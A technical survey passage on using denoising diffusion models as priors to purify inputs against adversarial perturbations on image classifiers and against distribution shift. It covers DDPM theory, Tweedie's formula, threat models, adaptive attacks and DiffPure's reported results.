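# Denoising diffusion models as general-purpose priors for robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation

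## What a denoising diffusion model learns, and what robustness and generalisation mean

A denoising diffusion model is a neural network that learns what a kind of data looks like by learning to remove noise from examples of it. Such models are best known as image generators, which start from pure static and remove a little noise at a time until they produce a new picture. What the network learns about which images are probable does not depend on any one task, so it can also be used in other systems. For example, an engineer can pass a photograph through the denoiser before giving it to a classifier, a program that assigns each image a label such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have tried this and several related methods against two weaknesses of classifiers: a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make them assign the wrong label, and their accuracy falls on inputs that differ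 from the training data, such as blurred photographs, drawings or, for sound, recordings from another microphone.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, split a diffusion model into two processes: a forward one that corrupts clean data with random noise, and a backward one in which a network takes the noise out again. The standard version comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and goes by the initials DDPM. Write x_0 for a clean image, treated as a long list of numbers (one per pixel and colour channel) on a scale from −1 to 1. Step t of the forward process shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little fresh noise:

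x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √β_t · u_t

The designer fixes the small number β_t in advance, α_t is 1 − β_t, and u_t is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Because a sum of independent normal noises is again normal, all the steps up to t collapse into one:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t is the product α_1·α_2·…·α_t, and ε is a single standard normal draw of the same size as the image. The first term is what remains of the image and the second is the noise. The index t therefore works as a noise level. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the weights on image and noise are about 0.95 and 0.32 at t = 100, and about 0.28 and 0.96 at t = 500. At t = 1,000 the weight on the image is 0.006, and practically nothing of it is left.

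Training needs no labels. The program picks a training image, a random t and a random ε, mixes them by the formula above, and has the network predict ε from the mixture. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the squared error. Averaged over images, noise levels and noise draws, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

where ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's prediction and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data and then dropped the bound's weighting of the different noise levels. That shifts effort away from very light noise and towards heavy noise, and it gave them better pictures.

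A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, since solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Mo, Zhou and Dasgupta (2026), in *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM*, substitute this into the loss and find that the squared error in the noise equals the squared error in the clean image times ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t). Minimising one therefore minimises the other at any fixed noise level, but the factor changes with the level. On the schedule above, the same squared error in the noise corresponds to roughly a hundred times as much squared error in the image at t = 500 as at t = 100.

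To go backwards, the program repeats one small step from a high t down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Here z is standard normal noise, drawn anew at each step and set to zero at the last, and σ_t sets its size. Ho and colleagues tried two formulas for σ_t², the simpler being β_t, and got similar results. The chain produces a new image if it starts from pure noise at t = 1,000, and a cleaned-up variant of a real image if it starts from that image noised to some middle level. Mo and colleagues prove that each step would reverse the forward process exactly if the true x_0 replaced the network's estimate of it, so the accuracy of the reversal depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

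### The best denoiser returns an average

Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy x_t, and the network has to give one answer for all of them. Suppose it answers a. Let m be the average of x_0 over all clean images that could have produced x_t, each weighted by how probable it is given x_t; in symbols, m = E[x_0 | x_t]. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[ ‖a − x_0‖² | x_t ] = ‖a − m‖² + E[ ‖m − x_0‖² | x_t ]

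Only the first part depends on a, and it is zero when a = m. So the best denoiser under squared error returns the average m. The weight of each candidate x_0 in that average is proportional to p(x_0), its probability among clean images, times exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_0‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)), which is larger when adding noise to x_0 is more likely to produce the noisy image x_t.

A toy case shows how the noise level affects the denoiser's output. Suppose the "images" are single numbers, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noisy value is 0.3. The weighted average of the two candidates is then m = tanh(√ᾱ_t · x_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)). At t = 100 this is 0.99, so the output is almost +1. At t = 500 it is 0.09, which is close to the midpoint and never occurs in the clean data. With real images, the midpoint is a blur. *Image Modeling* (Tekalp, 2026), a survey of six decades of image priors, similarly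 notes that in restoration, averaging over plausible solutions loses fine texture, while drawing one at random keeps the picture sharp but puts it further from the original. A single call to the denoiser gives the average, while the full reverse chain gives something closer to a random draw.

The average also carries information about probability. Let p_t be the density of noisy images at level t, that is, how thickly they lie around each point in the space of possible images. Its *score*, ∇ log p_t(x), is the gradient of the log density: the direction in which a small change to x raises its probability fastest. Tweedie's formula links the two:

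E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

The proof starts from the density p_t, which is a blend of normal bell curves, one centred on √ᾱ_t·x_0 for each clean image x_0. The log of a single curve has gradient (√ᾱ_t·x_0 − x_t)/(1 − ᾱ_t), and the gradient of the log of the blend is the average of these gradients, using the weights described above. Replacing x_0 by its average m and rearranging gives the formula. In terms of noise, the score is −E[ε | x_t]/√(1 − ᾱ_t), so dividing a trained noise predictor's output by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives an estimate of the score. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes denoising as a single uphill step on the log density of the noisy data. The identity is much older than diffusion models, and *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) credits Koichi Miyasawa with discovering it independently.

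### In what sense the model is a prior

In statistics, a prior describes what is probable before an observation is made. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence: the probability of a clean image x given an observation y is proportional to p(y | x)·p(x). The first factor depends on the task (how the blur or noise arose), but the prior p(x) does not, so one prior can serve many tasks. For decades engineers wrote priors by hand. One of the best known, total variation, treats images as flat patches with sharp edges and, as Tekalp recounts, turns smooth gradients into staircases. Later work, called plug-and-play, replaced the handwritten formula with an off-the-shelf denoiser. Diffusion models continue this line of work. The network returns the slope of the log probability, which is enough for most purposes, although it gives neither a formula for p(x) nor the probability of a particular image.

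Tweedie's formula concerns the noise-smoothed density p_t, which is close to the density of clean images only when t is small. At high t, the smoothing erases detail and the score mostly points towards the overall mean. The formula also holds only for the best possible denoiser. Tekalp notes that such a denoiser has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, whereas a practical convolutional network does not, so the network's output is not exactly the slope of any density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that estimates of the score are also less reliable where training examples are sparse. Finally, the prior describes the data the model trained on, so a pencil sketch is improbable under a model trained on photographs, even if a person can easily recognise its subject.

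### Attacks and resistance to them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that a classifier that labels x correctly mislabels x + δ. In images, the change is often too faint to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that any discussion of resistance should begin by stating which perturbations the attacker may use. A *threat model* specifies these perturbations and what the attacker knows about the system.

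The perturbation δ is usually limited in size. Under an ℓ∞ limit of r, no number in the image may change by more than r, so |δ_i| ≤ r for every i. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length √(Σ δ_i²), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may then move by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, about 3% of the range. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that used its full allowance everywhere would have ℓ2 length 1.74. In attacks run in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), the length was about 1.08. Both figures double on DDPM's −1 to 1 scale, so the scale matters when comparing the perturbation with the noise a diffusion model adds.

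Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack has altered each image within a specified limit. A better attack may succeed on images where this one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy, which rests on a proof, is a lower bound on that same quantity.

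An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes the direction of change in the image that most increases the classifier's error, takes a small step that way, and brings the result back within the size limit. If a denoiser processes the image before the classifier, an adaptive attacker computes that direction through both. Randomness in the defence makes this harder, because a direction computed for one draw of the noise may work poorly for the next. The attacker can average over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. An evaluator can also fix the draws and give the attack and defence the same ones, so that chance doesn't hide a weakness.

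Adversarial training is the standard alternative to diffusion-based defences. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level finds the largest loss that any allowed δ can cause on each training example, and the outer level chooses the classifier's weights to minimise the average of those losses. In practice, PGD attacks each batch of training images and the classifier learns from the attacked versions. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy at 8/255, a landmark in 2017. The method builds the threat model into the classifier, so a different threat model may require retraining.

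### Shifted data

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct labels unchanged. Fog, a new camera or a switch from photographs to paintings can change how a dog looks in an image, but the correct label is still "dog". *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is accuracy on such shifted data after training only on the original kind. Much of the work measures it by taking classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and testing them on three test sets derived from its list of classes.

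Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are of four kinds: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. For each corruption, their summary score adds up a classifier's errors over the five severities and divides by the total for AlexNet, an early network. It then averages the results over the corruptions, though many papers report accuracy instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, and to say so if they do. This request is hard to apply to diffusion models, because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruptions. An improvement on Gaussian noise is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation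 than an improvement on fog.

The assumption that corruption preserves an image's label can also fail at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) uses severity 5 for its main comparison. Scores at that level probably include some images that no method could classify correctly.

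The other two test sets contain renditions of objects rather than damaged photographs. ImageNet-R, introduced by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. The team searched Flickr for them, paid annotators to filter the results and had graduate students check the labels. ImageNet's annotators had been told to collect only photographs, so the renditions are a real shift from ImageNet's own images. An ordinary ResNet-50 network misclassifies 8% of photographs from these classes but 64% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch, introduced by Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, gathered with image searches for "sketch of"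 and the class name. Where too few images remained after cleaning, the team added flipped and rotated copies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats sketches as a subset of renditions, so gains on both test sets are not two independent confirmations.

Every ImageNet-C image was made from a clean photograph that a restoration method could in principle recover, but an image in these sets, such as a cartoon lighthouse, has no such original for a denoiser to restore. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method they tested helped consistently across different kinds of shift, and concluded that robustness is not a single quantity.

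### Three meanings that papers run together

Papers on adversarial defence often say that a method "generalises" when it withstands attacks it was not built for, as when a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations also withstands ℓ2 ones. Liu and Wei summarise earlier findings that adversarial training on one attack usually reduces robustness to others. This property is different from accuracy on shifted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over changes that nobody aimed at the classifier, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within the limit. A classifier can label nearly every foggy photograph correctly even if a small further change to any of them would make it fail. The two properties are also tested differently, since a benchmark such as ImageNet-R is a fixed set of files that a method can come to fit over years of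 tuning, whereas an adaptive attack is designed anew for each defence. "Robustness to unseen attacks" is the clearer name for the first property, and it leaves "out-of-distribution generalisation" for accuracy on shifted data.

Out-of-distribution detection is a third task, with its own literature on diffusion models that includes *GEPC* (2026). A detector flags unusual inputs instead of labelling them, so that the system can decline to answer. Sastry and colleagues test one training method separately on covariate shift, adversarial examples and detection. They reserve "out-of-distribution" for test examples whose labels do not occur in the training data. ImageNet includes dogs, so under this definition a sketch of a dog is not out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a sketch as a clear example of an out-of-distribution input, which the classifier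 should still label "dog".

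## Why one denoiser might help with both problems

An image with an adversarial perturbation and a photograph taken in fog are both improbable under the distribution of the classifier's training data. If classifiers fail on these images because they are unfamiliar, a denoiser that moves inputs back towards familiar ones might repair both. Researchers had this idea well before diffusion models became popular.

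### From denoising autoencoders to diffusion priors

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, blanked out a random share of the numbers in each input and trained a network, the denoising autoencoder, to fill them in. They wanted better starting weights for deep networks, but later work on defences adopted their geometric picture. Natural data lie near a thin, curved region (a *manifold*) in the space of possible inputs, and corruption usually moves a point off it. A network trained to undo the corruption therefore learns to move improbable points back towards the manifold, with bigger steps for points farther away.

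Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied such networks to attacked images of handwritten digits. The attacks fooled four small classifiers on almost every image. When the attacked images first passed through an autoencoder trained to remove light Gaussian noise, the classifiers' error rates fell to between 5% and 12%.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier trained on handwritten digits would fail on photographs of house numbers for much the same reason. To test this, they used PixelCNN, a generative model that computes an image's probability pixel by pixel. It typically gave attacked images a probability several orders of magnitude lower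 than clean ones. But they also found that random noise made images improbable without the same harm to accuracy. This weakens their explanation, since it shows that improbability alone does not make a classifier fail. Their defence changed each pixel within a small limit to make the image more probable, then passed it to an unmodified classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) puts the defence's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 46% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and describes an attack that cut this to 9%.

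*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a different generative model, a network G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For each input, the program searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then passes G(z) to the classifier instead.

Diffusion models entered this line of work in 2022. In *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors*, Graikos, Malkin and colleagues (2022) used an independently trained diffusion model as the prior p(x) and multiplied it by a constraint c(x, y), which scores how well x fits some further information y. They then searched for an x that makes the product large. In one experiment, the prior came from a model of faces and the constraint came from a separate classifier of facial attributes, such as eyeglasses. They point out that without the prior, the search would end in adversarial noise that fools the classifier.

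They also applied the method to new places, using a diffusion model trained on land-cover maps of Pittsburgh to help label images of Durham, Austin and Phoenix. The program worked from groups of similarly coloured pixels and from coarse labels, but did not use the colours themselves. Because the prior described the maps rather than the images, it still applied when the colour of the ground changed.

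Chen, Yan and Dong (2023) state the common view most explicitly in *Adversarial defense based on distribution transfer*. They see no essential difference between adversarial examples and out-of-distribution samples, and treat adversarial robustness as a corner case of out-of-distribution generalisation. They argue that a classifier's loss rises faster under an adversarial change than under ordinary data augmentation, so an attack amounts to picking the worst samples near the data. This argument ranks inputs by difficulty, but does not establish that they are difficult for the same reason or have the same remedy. Their main results, such as 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, are for attacked images and so address only the adversarial half of the proposal.

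### What the denoiser does not need

One practical appeal of a denoiser is that it can be trained on clean data without labels. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) stress that training requires neither the attack nor the classifier, so an engineer can put the denoiser in front of an existing classifier and hope to resist unforeseen attacks. The same reasoning applies to shifted data, such as foggy photographs, which nobody has to collect in advance.

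The settings still reflect some knowledge of the problem. Song and colleagues set the limit on their own pixel changes above the attacker's. In DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' method of adding noise to an input and then denoising it, the designer must pick a noise level that suits the size of the perturbation. *NAPPure* (2025) states that purification methods rely on the denoising ability of diffusion models and don't account for how an adversarial example was made.

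### How noise brings two distributions together

The best-known theoretical argument for DiffPure concerns the noise. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q that of attacked ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising to level t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(p_t‖q_t) = E[ log p_t(x) − log q_t(x) ], with x drawn from p_t

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as samples become easier to tell apart. Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues is that noise always reduces it:

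d/dt D(p_t‖q_t) ≤ 0, with equality only when p_t = q_t

The proof connects the rate of decrease to the scores of the two distributions. If noise arrives continuously at rate β(t), then

d/dt D(p_t‖q_t) = −½ · β(t) · E[ ‖∇ log p_t(x) − ∇ log q_t(x)‖² ]

The divergence keeps falling as long as the scores differ. Nie and colleagues infer that adding enough noise makes the perturbation negligible, and that a good reverse process started from the noised images produces clean ones.

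The theorem does not specify how much noise is enough. For a single image and its attacked version, the noisy copies form two bell curves whose centres lie √ᾱ_t·δ apart, and the divergence is ᾱ_t‖δ‖²/2(1 − ᾱ_t). For whole distributions, the divergence is at most the average of these single-image values. The CIFAR-10 attacks that Liu and Wei ran had length 1.08, or 2.16 on DDPM's scale. At t = 100 the single-image divergence is therefore about 20, and an observer who knew both images could tell which one lay under the noise more than 99.9% of the time. At t = 500 the divergence is about 0.2 and the observer would be right only 62% of the time, but the weight on the image has dropped to 0.28. At moderate noise levels, then, the noise alone does not hide the perturbation, and much depends on how the denoiser handles it.

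The theorem's conclusion also holds if q is the distribution of foggy photographs rather than attacked ones, so the argument seems to cover both problems. But p could also be photographs of cats and q photographs of dogs, and noise would bring those together too. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) therefore notes that the theorem does not guarantee that a cleaned image keeps its class. A program that ignored its input and returned a random clean photograph would match the clean distribution perfectly, but it would be useless because the class of its output would not depend on the input.

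### Weighing plausibility against closeness

A second argument deals with individual images. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, asked what an ideal reverse process returns if it starts from an input x that has been scaled by √ᾱ_t but has no noise added. Writing ᾱ for ᾱ_t, the probability of each clean image x_0 is

p(x_0 | x) ∝ p(x_0) · exp( −ᾱ‖x_0 − x‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ) )

This is Bayes' rule again, with the same weights as in the best denoiser's average. The prior p(x_0) gives more weight to plausible images, and the exponential gives more weight to images close to the input. With σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, the variance of the noise relative to the unscaled image, the exponential becomes exp(−‖x_0 − x‖²/2σ²). If the defence also adds noise, the formula still holds with x + σε in place of x. When σ is small, the exponential dominates and the output keeps most of the perturbation, but when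 σ is large, the prior dominates and the output may be a different image.

Xiao and colleagues use the formula to work out when the right image wins. Suppose the program returns the single most probable clean image, and the candidates are the true image x_0 and a rival x′ from another class at distance D. The true image wins if the perturbation moves the input towards the rival by less than

D/2 + (σ²/D) · log( p(x_0)/p(x′) )

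With D = 10 and σ² = 0.25, the attacker has to cover half the distance, 5, if the two images are equally probable, and 7.5 if the true image is e^100 times as probable as its rival. Ratios that large are plausible because an image's probability is a product over thousands of numbers. But the same term makes an unusual image, such as an odd but genuine photograph of a dog, easier to turn into something else. If the rival is e^100 times as probable as the true image, the attacker has to cover only 2.5.

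### An example with two directions

The formula has a simple solution for Gaussian data that shows which changes a denoiser removes. Suppose each clean "image" is a pair of independent numbers with mean zero, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 0.01. The data form a long, thin cloud. The long direction represents the ways real images differ from each other, and the short direction represents changes that real images hardly ever show.

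Add noise of variance σ² to each number. For a number whose clean variance is λ, the average clean value given the noisy value y is

E[x_0 | y] = λ/(λ + σ²) · y

The best denoiser thus multiplies each number by λ/(λ + σ²), and any perturbation of that number along with it. At σ² = 0.25, which on DDPM's schedule corresponds to about t = 145, the factors are:

- 0.01/0.26, so about 4% of a perturbation survives in the short direction;
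- 4/4.25, so about 94% survives in the long direction.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem, because the denoiser then removes more of the image's own content along with the perturbation. At σ² = 4 (about t = 400), it halves both in the long direction. A random reverse chain keeps the same fractions of a perturbation as the denoiser if its random draws stay fixed. A deterministic chain, which adds no fresh noise on the way back, keeps the square roots of these fractions (20% and 97% at σ² = 0.25), so it removes less.

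*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for which changes a denoiser preserves. The Jacobian of a denoiser is the matrix that describes how small changes in its input alter its output. For the best denoiser, it equals Cov[x_0 | y]/σ², the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y, divided by the noise variance. The denoiser therefore preserves changes along directions in which those candidate images differ. In the Gaussian case, the rule reduces to λ/(λ + σ²). For photographs, the directions depend on the image, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that trained denoisers preserve wave-like patterns along contours and across smooth regions. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) notes that the rule holds only for the ideal denoiser,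 so it is only approximate for trained networks.

Liu and Wei reach a similar conclusion about diffusion models. They attribute the shrinkage to scores that point towards the data from either side. Changes that move off the manifold shrink, while changes along it mostly remain.

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can put the whole perturbation into directions that survive denoising, and a classifier has to be sensitive to at least some of these because they include the differences between classes. For shifted data, the example suggests that the benefit will depend on the kind of shift. A denoiser should remove pixel noise well, because most of the change it makes never appears in clean photographs. Fog mainly alters brightness and contrast, which vary a great deal among ordinary photographs, so much of its effect will probably remain.

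### Objections

The prior models only its own training distribution. Xiao and colleagues note that an ideal reverse process always returns something from the region where the training data lie. That helps a classifier trained on the same data, but it doesn't ensure the right label. Given a pencil sketch of a dog, a model of photographs should return a photograph, but the formula favours closeness in pixel values rather than in subject, so the photograph may not show a dog.

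Shifts are also much larger than attacks by this measure, so a noise level that suits attacks may be too low for shifts. Brightening every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 on the −1 to 1 scale is a change of length 16.6, against 2.16 for the attacks above. At t = 100, the closeness factor multiplies the probability of the attacked image's original by about e^−20, and that of the brightened image's original by e^−1200. At t = 500, the factor for the brightened image's original is about e^−12. *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (2024) describes the same pattern in the network's behaviour: with enough noise, any image looks like the denoiser's training data, but with little noise, the image's artefacts still show and the denoiser's predictions become unreliable.

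Raising the noise has a cost, since it destroys useful detail as well. Theorem 3.2 of Nie and colleagues limits the distance between the purified image x̂_0 and the clean one. With high probability,

‖x̂_0 − x_0‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + A·σ + B·log(1/√ᾱ)

where A depends mainly on the number of pixels and B on the largest score the network can output. Both added terms grow with t, so the bound is smallest at t = 0, where no purification takes place. It caps the damage from noise and does not demonstrate a benefit. Nie and colleagues argue for a middle level, high enough to remove small perturbations but low enough to keep the subject of the picture.

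Nguyen and colleagues call the damage *purification error* and illustrate it with data that cluster around −1 and +1. An exact calculation for the toy case from the previous section shows that an ideal reverse chain starting from a noised +1 ends at −1 in about 0.25% of runs at t = 100 and 46% at t = 500. Images of different classes differ in thousands of numbers, so they remain distinguishable at higher noise levels than single numbers do, but noise will erase fine distinctions between similar classes first.

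An attacker can also target the denoiser, since it is itself a neural network. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio attacked an autoencoder and a convolutional classifier as one network and found the combination easier to fool than the classifier alone. The average distortion needed to cause errors fell from 0.095 to 0.038. (This autoencoder had learned from adversarial examples, but they report the same weakness in those trained on Gaussian noise.) They suggested that the autoencoder had extra blind spots because it learned without any knowledge of the classification task, which is also what makes a denoiser easy to reuse. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists the vulnerability of diffusion models' reverse process to adversarial images as an open difficulty. Later measurements also cast doubt on the idea that purification returns an image to its clean original.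 Liu and Wei found that purified images lie farther from the original than the attacked images do, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification more often smooths or redirects a perturbation than reverses it.

### Three versions of the claim

"One denoiser helps with both problems" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

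The *weights claim* is that a single trained network improves both robust accuracy and accuracy on shifted data without retraining. An engineer who wants one component for both problems needs this claim to hold. The noise level can differ between the two uses, because a diffusion model takes the noise level t as an input and uses the same weights at every level. A proper test measures both kinds of accuracy with the same network.

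The *recipe claim* is that one procedure works for both problems, possibly with different networks. In DiffAug, for example, Sastry and colleagues add noise to each training image, denoise it in one step and train a classifier on the result. They report that this improves accuracy under covariate shift, certified accuracy and out-of-distribution detection for two types of classifier. DiffAug changes how the classifier learns, so it loses the advantage of leaving an existing classifier unchanged. The land-cover experiment by Graikos and colleagues also supports the recipe claim, because it needed a new diffusion model trained on maps.

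The *objective claim*, the weakest, is that learning to denoise produces networks useful against both problems, even if each problem requires its own network, data and procedure. *Classification-denoising networks* (2024) gives a reason to expect this, because classifiers can fit even random labels and are easy to attack, whereas denoisers seem neither to overfit nor to memorise their training data. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers memorised the training faces when there were 100 or fewer. Two networks trained on separate sets of faces produced nearly identical images only when there were about 100,000 training faces. That result concerns new faces from the same collection, not attacked or shifted ones.

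A network that passed the test for the weights claim would also support the objective claim, but the reverse does not hold. If one denoiser resisted attacks and a different one corrected fog, that would show that denoising is useful to learn, but not whether one model can do both jobs.

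## Cleaning an input before classification

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) puts a denoiser in front of a classifier without changing either network. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that Blau et al. developed a very similar method at the same time, but most later purifiers build on DiffPure.

### DiffPure step by step

The designer first picks a noise level t*, usually one for all inputs. Nie and colleagues write it as a fraction of the full schedule, so t* = 0.1 means step 100 of 1,000. For each input x_a, attacked or not, the program then does three things:

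1. It noises x_a to level t* with the forward process.
2. It runs the random reverse chain from t* down to 0.
3. It gives the resulting image to the classifier, which assigns the label.

Both networks are pretrained and stay frozen. Nie and colleagues used public denoisers trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The ImageNet denoiser was unconditional, meaning it took no class label as input. The classifiers were standard networks that had not been trained on attacked or purified images.

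### How much noise to add

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, an attack limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most 0.06. At step 100, ᾱ is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times that limit. As the previous section showed, this noise still does not hide the perturbation as a whole, because the perturbation's pattern extends over 3,072 values. The denoiser has to remove the pattern, and the noise level determines how large a change it treats as noise.

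Adding too little noise leaves much of the attack in place. At step 10 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the denoiser makes small corrections. In the earlier example with a long and a short direction, 84% of a perturbation in the short direction remains after denoising at step 10, compared with 8% at step 100. But too much noise may change the label. At step 500 the reverse chain has to generate most of the detail, so it may turn a blurry cat into a convincing dog.

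Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy under one of their attacks from 77.4% to 81.4%. Even the lower setting noticeably reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured 96.8% clean accuracy for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 89.2% with DiffPure in front of it.

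The best noise level also depends on the attack and the data. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 against weaker ℓ2 attacks, and 0.15 on ImageNet. They used 0.4 or 0.5 on the portraits, where the attacker's limit was twice as large and the classifier only had to detect one attribute, such as eyeglasses. A later method, sample-specific noise injection, gives each input its own level. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes this method as estimating the level from the size of the diffusion model's score at that input.

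### The claims of 2022

An adaptive attack on DiffPure has to compute gradients through the whole reverse chain. Ordinary backpropagation stores every step's intermediate results, which takes too much memory for 100 denoiser calls. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation along the chain and uses constant memory. With these gradients they ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, averaging over 20 noise draws per step. Because this takes so much computation, they measured robust accuracy on 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

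On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier (a common mid-sized network) with DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design reached 65.2% without extra training data. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the two approaches were level at about 78%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. With DeiT-S, a small transformer, DiffPure reached 43.2% and adversarial training 35.5%.

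On the portraits, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers built on other generative models. They used a different attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes a simple approximation when it computes the gradient. At 16/255, the eyeglasses classifier kept 90.6% accuracy with DiffPure and 75.0% with the best alternative. For smiles, which are harder to recognise, accuracy was 59.1% with DiffPure and 40.4% with the best alternative.

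The largest gaps were for unseen attacks, and every attack is unseen for DiffPure. Nie and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.125 against three kinds of attack. One of them, StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Defence | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | ℓ2, limit 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
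| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure's lead was smallest on StAdv, the only one of the three attacks that does not add a small pattern to the image. *NAPPure* later argued that standard purification is a solution specific to additive perturbations.

Later tests lowered these figures. Nguyen and colleagues list DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 46.8%, down from 70.6% in 2022 with the same classifier design. The newer figure comes from PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step. They also note that the adjoint method only approximates the gradient and can overstate robust accuracy. A later section covers these re-evaluations.

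In a 2022 test, AutoAttack reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero when it targeted the classifier alone. Passing the same attacked images through DiffPure first raised accuracy to 89.6%, about the same as on clean images. The dispute is over how well purification works against attacks that take it into account.

Nie and colleagues note that purification is slow and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. This sensitivity may also be a problem when the same component is used on shifted data, where changes of colour and contrast are common.

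### The running cost

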